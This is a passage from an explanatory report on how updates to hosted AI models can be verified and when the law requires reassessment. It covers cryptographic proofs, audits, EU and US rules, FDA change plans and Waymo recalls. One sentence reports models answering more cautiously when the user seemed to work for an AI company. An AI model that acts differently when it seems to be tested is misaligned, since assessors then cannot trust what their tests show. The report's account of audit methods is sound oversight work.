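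The proofs also leave out parts of the service. By default, FlashProve checks only one token per proof. It doesn't check the random choice of tokens, and an answer that the provider cut short passes as a complete one. Sable covers the whole answer, including the random choices and where the answer ends. But Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing proofs for language models cover only the model's computation. A provider could run the right model on invented search results and still produce a valid proof.

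FlashProve's commitment also supports at most 688,127 batches of proofs. After that, the provider has to publish a new commitment, which outsiders could mistake for a model update unless the provider also proved that the weights had not changed.

FlashProve-Next, a separate project by an independent researcher named Song, tries to fill some of these gaps. The provider commits to its hidden system prompt and its rule for choosing words as well as the model's weights, keeps its normal software, and proves only a random sample of the computation. The proof doesn't cover safety filters that run as separate models, so a change to one could go unnoticed. At the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. Song chose this threshold to catch wholesale cheating, such as swapping in a cheaper model, and stricter settings require more computation. The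 largest model timed in full has only 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds.

### Cheaper checks

A checker who has the model's weights doesn't need a full proof. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records the 128 largest numbers in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens. The provider encodes these numbers and their positions as a polynomial that takes up 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space needed to store the whole layer. The checker runs the prompt and answer through the model together, which is faster than generating the answer one token at a time, and compares the numbers. Large numbers vary little between machines, so the method tolerates normal rounding differences. In tests on three small open models, it detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms.

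The checker also needs the full prompt, including any hidden instructions. TOPLOC therefore works for a closed model only if the provider trusts the auditor with both the weights and the prompt.

Providers can also save money by proving only a few answers, chosen at random. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of its model and sends with every answer a commitment that fixes the scores used to choose each token. An auditor later picks some answers, and the provider must prove how far those scores are from the published model's. The provider needs to store only about 1 KB per token.

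If a provider uses the wrong model for a share *q* of its answers, the chance that *n* random checks catch it at least once is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A 99% chance of catching it takes 44 checks if *q* is 10% and about 460 if *q* is 1%. At Sable's price, 460 checks would cost roughly $29. Checks on a larger model would cost more, but an auditor could probably afford them every month.

Some methods that require less computation provide weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) defines security as catching a provider that substitutes a model from a specified class. If that class doesn't include slightly retrained versions of the original, a small update might go undetected.

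*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) covers both how an update is made and how it is used. The provider saves and hashes intermediate results while fine-tuning a model, and the customer recomputes selected parts inside secure hardware. This can confirm that the provider carried out the training it described, but not that the training improved the model.

All of these methods need the provider's cooperation, as the survey *From Models to Services* (2026) points out for zkLLM and TOPLOC. Without that cooperation, an outsider can only compare answers.

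### Following one update

No provider is known to combine all these pieces, but the hospital's update could pass through such a system like this:

1. On the morning of 3 March, the provider hashes the compressed weights, the system prompt, the filter settings and the serving software. It combines the hashes into one code and adds that code to the update record.
2. It submits the record to a public log, which returns a proof that the entry is there. A patients' group and a university save the new root.
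3. The provider's servers load the new version. From then on, each answer comes with the number of the log entry and a commitment to the scores behind it.
4. On 10 March, an auditor with an ordinary customer account asks the chatbot about a drug dose and saves the answer and the commitment.
5. The auditor then tells the provider that this answer is up for checking. The provider proves that the weights and system prompt in the log entry produce the committed scores, and supplies the hardware certificate for the filters and software.
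6. The auditor checks the proof, the certificate and the log entry against the saved root.

If the provider had secretly gone back to the old weights on 8 March, the proof would fail at step 5. The provider could not change the scores by then, because it had committed to them before it knew which answer the auditor would pick. If it had changed only a filter, the proof would pass, but the certificate would show the change. A successful check would confirm that this answer came from the recorded version, but not that the advice in it was sound.

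### Assessors inside the company

People with inside access can examine things that a proof leaves out, such as why a company made a change and which tests it ignored. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains that an auditor who can only send queries can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. The paper recommends access to the model's inner workings and documents such as deployment details and internal test results.

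An inside auditor could also audit continuously, replacing periodic reviews with ongoing checks. Software does most of this checking, so it depends on what the system logs. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 open-source projects that used tools for privacy, fairness, security or explaining decisions. Of 5,733 uses of these tools, 5,120 concerned privacy and only 118 fairness. Developers often logged accuracy but not measures of fairness or privacy.

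The researchers want developers to log those measures too, including fairness between groups and between individuals, the strength of privacy protection, and how much each input affected a decision. Developers supported the proposal in a survey, but only 22 replied, 0.8% of those asked. Hosted commercial models may also have better logs than open-source projects. For the hospital's chatbot, the proposal would mean logging error rates for different groups of patients after every update.

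Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. In October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

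Whether these assessors see updates between major releases depends on which internal systems they can use. An assessor with an employee's access might be able to read the deployment logs, where a new system prompt or routing rule would appear. OpenAI's assessors each work within an agreed scope, and one whose scope was a single new model might have no reason to check those logs. A delay in reporting could matter more for a small update than for a major release, because the company might have changed the model again by the time the report came out.

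In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed several experts who doubted Amodei's plan. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, worried that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff would find it hard to criticise them. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also distrusted the company's right to redact. Amodei has said that Anthropic could not remove a finding for being unfavourable, but readers can't check what was redacted. A company can also stop granting access, which gives assessors a reason to stay on good terms with it.

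Models may also behave differently when inside assessors test them. In August 2026, Transluce reported that models answered somewhat more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but assessors should also test the model from ordinary accounts.

Recording and verifying updates need not expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues describe arrangements that let auditors run any test on a model without being able to copy its weights. A hash reveals nothing useful about the weights. A company that has just closed a security hole can log the hash of its fix immediately and publish the details once attackers can no longer use them.

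Privacy is harder to protect, because records that let auditors check real conversations may contain private information. Auditors can mostly avoid this problem by checking only answers to their own questions, as in the hospital example, if the company can't recognise their accounts. But this would not help a patient who wanted to know why the chatbot gave particular advice. The provider would need to keep that conversation, with the patient's permission, or at least a commitment to it that the patient could later check against a saved copy.

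Even complete records may go unread. Chiodo told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Cursor's fastest schedule for Composer would produce more than 1,100 entries a month, at eight fields per update. Software can check most of them for missing fields, failed tests or mismatched hashes, and leave the exceptions to people.

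Inside assessors could also check the public log for missing entries, which cryptography can't detect. Abraham and Bucknall suggest measuring the coverage gap, the share of deployed versions that have no entry in the log. An assessor who found 40 versions in the company's deployment system but only 34 of them in its public log would report a gap of 15%, a figure unlikely to reveal a trade secret.

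## When does the law require an updated model to be assessed again?

Even with a complete public log of a model's updates, someone would have to decide which ones call for a new assessment. Lawmakers in the European Union and some American states have written rules for this. Most of these rules depend on whether a change is "substantial" or "material". Abraham and Bucknall point out that governance frameworks often use these words without clearly defining them.

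The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules. It regulates AI systems, such as a tool for ranking job applicants, separately from general-purpose models, such as the language model inside that tool. An update can therefore require a new assessment of the tool but not of the model.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The Act's strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems. These include many systems used in hiring, education and law enforcement, and the safety components of some regulated products. The vendor (the Act calls it the "provider") must make sure that the system passes a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

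The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment for a substantially modified system, even if only its current user continues to use it. Under the Commission's *Article 3*, an update is a substantial modification if the vendor did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

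Article 43 also has an exception for systems that keep learning after release. Changes to such a system don't count as substantial modifications if the vendor determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. But the definition of a substantial modification already leaves out planned changes to any system, so a vendor that planned from the start to replace the language model in its hiring tool could probably rely on the definition alone.

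The meaning of "affects" is less clear. The definition isn't limited to changes that make compliance worse, so read literally, it could include an update that makes a tool more accurate. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, goes further, covering any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. A recital can help a court interpret an article but can't override it.

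CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes are likely to be a substantial modification unless the initial assessment anticipated them. If they are, the retailer would take over the vendor's legal duties for the modified system because it made the changes.

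CERRE also describes four smaller changes that are harder to classify:

- The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies.
- It retrains the tool on the past year's applications, which slightly changes how well the tool works for different groups.
- It lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version, and the tool's accuracy changes significantly.

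The answer for the last of these depends largely on what the vendor wrote in the initial assessment. CERRE observes that vendors can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the assessment's scope. A vendor that planned for "future improvements to the model" might try to avoid reassessment indefinitely, so the strictness of the exemption depends on how strictly reviewers check the plan. Medical regulators have dealt with this problem by approving detailed plans, called predetermined change control plans, before release.

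CERRE cites the Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a company doesn't have to repeat tests for a new assessment on aspects of a product that a modification didn't change. The guide also allows companies to treat software updates that don't affect compliance as maintenance.

A model can also change without any decision by the vendor, as when Google redirected gemini-3.7-flash. Once the high-risk rules apply, the vendor of a hiring tool built on such a model will have to judge whether the switch was substantial, though it may not notice the switch. A 2026 amendment to the Act requires vendors and their model suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical access the vendor needs to comply, and makes breaches punishable by fines. The amendment doesn't expressly mention notice of updates, and Facchini found no public contract that guaranteed it, so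 vendors would be wise to demand it.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

That amendment was part of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The Omnibus did not change the definition of substantial modification or the reassessment rule, but it postponed the requirements that systems are assessed against, which had been due to apply from August 2026. Those requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

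Systems already on the market on those dates are exempt until they undergo "significant changes in their designs", though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The EU doesn't define "significant changes", and the phrase can't mean the same as "substantial modification", because an older system may never have had a conformity assessment under the Act, so there would be no record of which changes its vendor had planned.

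According to the Omnibus, the exemption also covers new units of the same "type and model" as one already sold. This rule suits mass-produced machines but is harder to apply to a hosted service, where every customer may use the same copy and the vendor keeps changing it.

The exemption gives vendors a reason not to improve old systems. Suppose a company launches a hiring tool in November 2027. If it replaces the language model a year later and a regulator considers this a significant design change, the tool would have to meet all the high-risk requirements. The company could avoid these requirements by keeping the old model, but probably not for long, because most providers retire their models within a year or two.

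Vendors still have little official guidance on when an updated model must be assessed again. In June 2026, CERRE reported that the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the full set of technical standards for high-risk systems, and had published only the one on quality management.

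### A provider's own updates to its models

Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission will interpret them. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk to public safety or society. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

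When a provider develops its own model further, the result still counts as the same model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that everything the provider builds on one large pre-training run, including later fine-tuning, belongs to that model's lifecycle. DeepSeek's V3-0324, released in March 2025, used the same pre-trained base as V3, so it would count as the same model despite its much better results in mathematics.

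The provider's duties still apply for as long as the model is on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that providers must keep their documentation up to date throughout a model's lifecycle. An update can invalidate a high-risk system's assessment, but providers of general-purpose models have a continuing duty with no clear moment when they must test again.

The Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2026, although they have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. So far it has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies, according to the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

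### The one-third threshold for everyone else

Another company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that this is judged case by case, but the Commission generally presumes a significant change if the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original did. *EU AI Act unpacked 27* (Freshfields) adds fallback figures for companies that don't know the original compute and can't estimate it.

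| Original model | Training compute | Threshold for a modifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, compute known | 6 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Systemic risk, compute known | 9 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Ordinary, compute unknown | – | 3.3 × 10²² |
| Systemic risk, compute unknown | – | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

Because of the fallback figures, a provider that keeps its compute secret can create legal duties for its customers. A company that spent 5 × 10²⁴ operations modifying the second model in the table would be well below the threshold if it knew the original compute. If it couldn't find out, it would be above the fallback threshold and would become the provider of a new model.

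Few companies will come near either figure. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of training data, so for the same model, a third of the compute means about a third of the data. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would have to train it on about 5 trillion more. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens would use about one five-thousandth as much compute.

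The compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes. Kaplan's fine-tuning of a small model on harmful medical answers worsened its answers to unrelated questions, but would have been far below the compute threshold. The Commission set the threshold high so that most developers could adapt models without taking on a provider's duties. Even a company that exceeds it has to document only its own changes and new training data.

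The Commission's FAQ doesn't explain whether several modifications count together. If a company fine-tuned a model four times, using 10% of the original compute each time, it would have used 40% in total without exceeding a third in any single step.

### When a provider has to update its Model Report

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, comes closer to a rule for reassessment. Companies can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories with systemic-risk models send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report, which describes the risks they found and explains why they consider those risks acceptable.

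Signatories must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The cause could be further training, access to new tools, a different use of the model or a serious incident. If signatories deliberately change a model already on the market, they must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. They must also send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant has changed.

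This rule sensibly depends on whether the old argument for safety still holds rather than on which component changed, so it could cover a new system prompt or the removal of a filter. But the company is the first to judge whether its own argument has weakened, and the AI Office might never hear about an update the company considered minor.

Providers also test new versions on live users before a full release, and CERRE finds the law unclear on these tests too. The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not "testing in real-world conditions". It allows such tests of high-risk systems under set conditions, but CERRE found no equivalent provision for general-purpose models. If giving 1% of users a new version counts as a release, the provider's duties apply before the test starts. Otherwise, those users may get a version that nobody has fully assessed.

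### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier models, which it defines as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include in the report a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risk.

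The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer has to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A company could decide that only large changes require one, but it would have to say so publicly, and California can fine it for not following its own framework.

SB 53 does add up small changes in one respect, because later fine-tuning counts toward the 10²⁶-operation threshold for a frontier model. A model first trained with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations would cross that threshold after another 6 × 10²⁴, even if the developer spread them over twenty updates.

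New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, had a more specific trigger for reassessment. It covered systems that make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. A deliberate change counted as substantial if it created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. The deployer then had 90 days to complete a new impact assessment. Changes to a learning system didn't count if the initial assessment had covered them, much as in the EU. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect, so its wording is more useful as an example of how to draft a trigger than as a guide to employers' duties today.

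### The companies' own triggers

SB 53 gives company safety frameworks legal weight, but the frameworks differ on when a model should be tested again. Google DeepMind's September 2025 edition calls for a further risk assessment if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. OpenAI's April 2025 edition calls for new testing when an update brings unexpectedly large gains in capability. It also calls for testing when the company significantly changes how it deploys an existing model, such as by allowing customers to fine-tune it, if the change means the earlier reports no longer apply.

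The October 2024 edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (which also counts improvements in training methods) or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. In 2026 the company moved to publishing risk reports every few months.

These triggers mostly depend on whether a model has become more capable. If a provider weakened a safety filter on an unchanged model, the model would become more dangerous but no more capable. OpenAI's clause on deployment could cover this change, but a trigger based on capability alone would not.

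### Four updates under three sets of rules

In July 2026, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. The table compares this kind of update with three others. The last column applies if the model is above California's compute threshold.

| Update | High-risk system (EU) | General-purpose model (EU, with the Code) | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Reassess if unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose | Same model; new report if the case for safety is materially weaker | Unclear, probably no report |
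| New safety filter, same weights | Unclear if the filter only improves compliance | Same model; probably no new assessment if the filter is stronger | Unclear, probably no report |
| Fine-tune | Depends on the plan and the effect | Provider's own: same model. Another company's: new model above one third | Report if "substantially modified" |
| New model behind an old alias | Depends on whether the vendor planned for it | New model if it comes from a new pre-training run | Report for a new frontier model |

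A stronger filter in the Fable 5 update would not have weakened Anthropic's case that the model's risks were acceptable, so the Code would probably not have required a new assessment first. Removing a filter could weaken that case, so the Code might then require one. Under SB 53, the answer depends on whether a filter is part of the "model". The law defines a frontier model by its training, which suggests that a filter is not part of it, but no court has ruled on this.

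The answer could differ for a company that had built a high-risk product on Fable 5. If the new filter blocked some legitimate medical questions, a tool that sorted patients by urgency might become less accurate and need a new assessment. CERRE suggests the Commission's guidelines should cover changes to filters and system prompts as well as to models, and list examples of changes that do and don't count.

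A provider can't avoid the rules in the last row by keeping an old alias for an updated model, but a customer who sees only the alias may not know that the rules apply.

### Setting the threshold

If small changes trigger a full reassessment, companies will hesitate to make quick fixes like the one OpenAI made to reduce ChatGPT's flattery. ChatGPT is not generally a high-risk system, but a medical chatbot might have the same problem, and patients would be worse off if the vendor had to wait for an assessor before fixing it.

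The EU has also begun to require some fixes. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate sexualised images of real people without their consent, as Grok did. The ban can apply to a system not designed for this if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards to prevent them and to correct reported misuse. A provider in that position can't leave the system as it is, so it would make little sense for another part of the Act to delay the fix.

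The phrase "affects compliance" could be read as covering only new or greater risks. CERRE points to the Commission's draft guidance on the EU's cybersecurity law, which takes this approach to software updates. But the company decides whether its patch only reduces risk, and it can be wrong, as the overly broad patches in *PatchBench* show. A better rule would let a company release an urgent fix at once, as long as it logs the change and completes the tests within a short, fixed period.

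A high threshold has the opposite problem, because small updates can add up without any one of them reaching it. The AI Act's definition partly deals with this by referring to the initial assessment rather than the previous version. But the definition also refers to "a change" in the singular, so a vendor could argue that no single change affected compliance.

Regular deadlines are a simple safeguard against this, because they don't depend on anyone judging a particular update. The Code's six-monthly reports and New York City's annual bias audits work this way. But deadlines would do little about a harmful change made the day after a report. Companies need both regular deadlines and a requirement to reassess after large changes.

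An update to one AI system can cause problems in another without the law necessarily requiring either to be assessed again. CERRE describes an example in a hospital, where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's vendor retrains it, as its approved plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. Its risk scores now mean something slightly different, so the second system may raise alarms too late or too often. The retraining isn't a substantial modification, and nobody has changed the second system. The hospital would have to rely on the second vendor's monitoring, or on its own staff noticing that the alarms had become less reliable.

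## How does approving changes in advance work for medical devices and vehicles?

In CERRE's hospital example, the first vendor could retrain its system without a new assessment because it had an approved plan for doing so. Such plans are a response to a choice described in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2019). Once a regulator has found a medical AI system safe and effective, it can authorise only that version or let the algorithm keep learning. A locked algorithm stays the same while scanners, treatments and patients change, but if the algorithm keeps learning, doctors may be using a version that nobody has reviewed.

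The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a draft framework for updates to AI devices in April 2019. Babic and colleagues thought it might become a model for other countries. The framework led to the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes the updates it plans to make and the FDA reviews that description together with the device.

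### What a plan contains

Manufacturers normally have to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law created an exception in section 515C of the US food and drug law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a manufacturer can skip the new application if the change is consistent with a plan the FDA has already authorised and the device remains safe and effective. FDA staff explained in a webinar that the exception covers all types of device.

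For AI, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a plan with three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the planned changes.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will gather data, retrain the model, test it and release it, and what results it has to reach.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

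An authorised plan is binding, although the guidance isn't. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that the plan becomes part of the device's official description, so the company has to carry out updates exactly as specified. It needs a new application for any change that isn't listed in the plan or can't meet its criteria. A plan doesn't give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*.

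The FDA's solution is therefore closer to locking the model than to letting it learn freely. A device moves from one fixed version to the next, and the manufacturer tests each version before patients depend on it.

### One device and its update

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, analyses lung scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring disease that is hard to tell apart from some 200 others. It returns either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive". The FDA authorised it on 12 January 2024, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN220040*.

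In FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, reviewers disagreed with the company's statistical targets, which they thought favoured the device. The test data came from 300 patients between 2005 and 2018, so the results might not hold for newer scanners. The reviewers found a "small probable benefit" with high uncertainty, and required a further study on modern scans after release.

On 7 November 2025, the FDA cleared the same device with a change control plan, according to the public record reproduced in Innolitics' *Fibresolve (with PCCP)*. The plan lets Imvaria change the model's architecture, add training data, or add inputs other than images, such as age and lung function. Each new version must perform at least as well as the previous one, within statistical limits. If Imvaria departed from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety and did not apply for clearance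 again, the device would be "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes Imvaria staff, describes the first update under the plan. The team dates the plan to the original authorisation, but the FDA's review from that time doesn't mention one. Version 2 combines the original model with a newly trained one that also takes in the patient's age, sex and breathing-test result. When those are missing, the device uses version 1. The team tested both versions on the 300 patients from the original study.

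| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it flagged | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without it whom it did not flag | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The two versions disagreed on ten patients. Since version 2 got six more right overall, it must have corrected eight errors and made two new ones. This is a very smooth update by the compatibility score that Hatherley discusses, because version 2 kept 220 of the 222 answers that version 1 got right. The evidence that version 2 is more accurate is weaker, because if the versions were equally accurate, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as eight to two about 11% of the time.

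The plan required only non-inferiority rather than improvement, meaning that the confidence interval for the change had to stay above a set margin, here a loss of ten percentage points. The share of sick patients flagged rose by 3.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to +9.1, so version 2 passed easily.

A worse version could also have passed. If version 2 had come first and version 1 had been the update, the update would have missed three more sick patients than the original, and the interval would have run from −9.1 to +1.2, still within the margin. The team based the margin on the lower end of version 1's confidence interval, which was about ten points below its measured score. A small, uncertain original study therefore gives later updates more room to get worse. Losses could also accumulate if the company compared each version only with the one before. The plan limits this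 by also requiring every version to meet the original device's statistical targets.

The test also had the original study's weaknesses. It reused scans from 2005 to 2018, although the FDA had already questioned how well they represented current patients. Using the same scans made the comparison between versions more precise, because any difference had to come from the software. But the test couldn't show how either version performs on modern equipment, or how doctors would respond to the new version. Doctors' responses matter because the FDA was relying on teams of specialists to catch the device's false alarms. In *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (2020), Gerke, Babic and colleagues had argued for regulating medical AI as part of the system around it.

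### How many devices have plans, and what outsiders can read

Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans so far. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of 794 (5.4%) had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The low number partly reflects timing, since the FDA didn't finish its guidance on these plans for AI devices until December 2024. Dabek and colleagues suspect other barriers too but couldn't identify them.

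Of the 43 plans, 90% had a public list of modifications and 72% had everything the researchers looked for, including a plan to notify users. Among devices with a notification plan, 70% used changes to the label or instructions, while only 33% put a notice in the software. A doctor who learned to use the device a year ago probably wouldn't reread the instructions, so many of these notices would do little to reduce update opacity.

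*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* scored the public documents for 34 radiology devices on an eight-point scale. Scores ranged from zero to eight and averaged five. For nine devices, the FDA's database and the device's public summary disagreed, and the reviewers had to resolve the differences by hand. None of the summaries described continuous monitoring or a level of drift that would lead the company to retrain the model. The full plans may well contain these details, since companies don't have to publish everything they send to the FDA.

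According to *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, the FDA recommends that public summaries include the performance a modified device has to reach. In its summary for Fibresolve, Imvaria promises "non-inferior" performance but gives no number. Outsiders could find the ten-point margin in the company's paper, published almost nine months after the FDA cleared the plan.

### Approving how a carmaker handles updates

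Vehicle regulators outside the US have put more weight on how a manufacturer manages its updates. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from UNECE, the United Nations body that sets many international vehicle rules, requires a manufacturer to have a sound software update management system. The system consists of procedures for recording what software each vehicle has, checking whether an update affects any approved part, testing the update and delivering it safely. Before selling a type of vehicle under these rules, the manufacturer must show the system to be sound to an approval authority, which then issues a certificate valid for up to three years.

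The regulation also provides for an identification number, the RXSWIN, that connects a vehicle's software to its legal approval. In an example from the testing company UL, the number for steering software, which comes under UN Regulation 79, would begin with "RX79", followed by the manufacturer's code for that version. An inspector can read the number from the vehicle and check it against the approval. If an update changes the software enough to need a new or extended approval, the number has to change. Manufacturers also have to be able to restore the previous state if an update fails.

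The identifier from a hosted model's API does only part of what an RXSWIN does. A provider can change how it serves a model without changing the identifier, and the identifier isn't tied to any legal approval. But the RXSWIN also depends on the manufacturer, which assigns the number and is the first to judge whether an update affects an approved part.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, manufacturers may have to change their management systems to meet newer requirements, so a 2025 proposal would have certificates state which version of the regulation they refer to.

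### Recalls by software update

The US doesn't require approval before a carmaker sells a vehicle. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) deals with safety defects afterwards, mainly through recalls. A recall is a legal process in which the manufacturer reports the defect, identifies the affected vehicles and provides a free remedy. Owners don't need to take the vehicle to a garage if the remedy is software.

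Waymo owns its whole fleet of driverless taxis and can update every car itself, much as a provider updates a hosted model. As a result, some of its recalls have had unusual timing.

| Problem | Fix complete | Waymo's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting gates and chains | 26 December 2024 | May 2025 |
| Passing stopped school buses | 17 November 2025 | 10 December 2025 |
| Responding to police directing traffic | 6 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 |
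| Driving in closed freeway lanes | Not when announced | 19 November 2026 |

In the first three cases, the cars already had the fix before the recall. For the gates and chains, the recall covered software that Waymo had replaced more than four months earlier. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, Waymo's safety board decided on the recall to meet the company's reporting obligations, after Waymo had held discussions with the agency and told it about nine more collisions. The recall process still gave the public a dated account of a fault that a company could otherwise have patched without telling anyone.

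*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the two recalls of November 2026 covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles. One followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and the officer was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo was still working on a remedy for the other, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026). California had barred Waymo from its freeways the week before, and the company had then stopped freeway rides across the country, so passengers were not riding on freeways while it worked on the fix.

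### Have these schemes caught bad updates?

The school bus case is the best test because one update probably introduced a defect and a later one may not have fully removed it. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covered software from the release of 20 August 2025 until the release of 5 November, so the August release probably introduced the defect. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus, or began to, and then set off again while its lights were still flashing. Nobody had to approve the August release, and Waymo's own checks evidently missed the problem.

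People outside Waymo noticed its vehicles illegally passing school buses. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) traces NHTSA's first investigation to video from Atlanta. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) says the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November 2025, after Waymo updated the software. The NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, is examining other incidents from January 2026.

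On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the fix had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. The fix was therefore incomplete, but it may still have reduced the rate of incidents. If there were 20 incidents in the three months before the fix and 30 in the twelve months after it, for example, most would have come afterwards even though the monthly rate had fallen from 6.7 to 2.5. Outsiders can't calculate the real rates because, according to Bot Mutiny, the public filing omits the total. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

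The recall system did not stop either update, and NHTSA took almost a year to ask a formal question about the second. But it could ask that question only because Waymo had been required to name the defect, the affected software and the date of the fix. A regulator would often have none of this information about a hosted chatbot.

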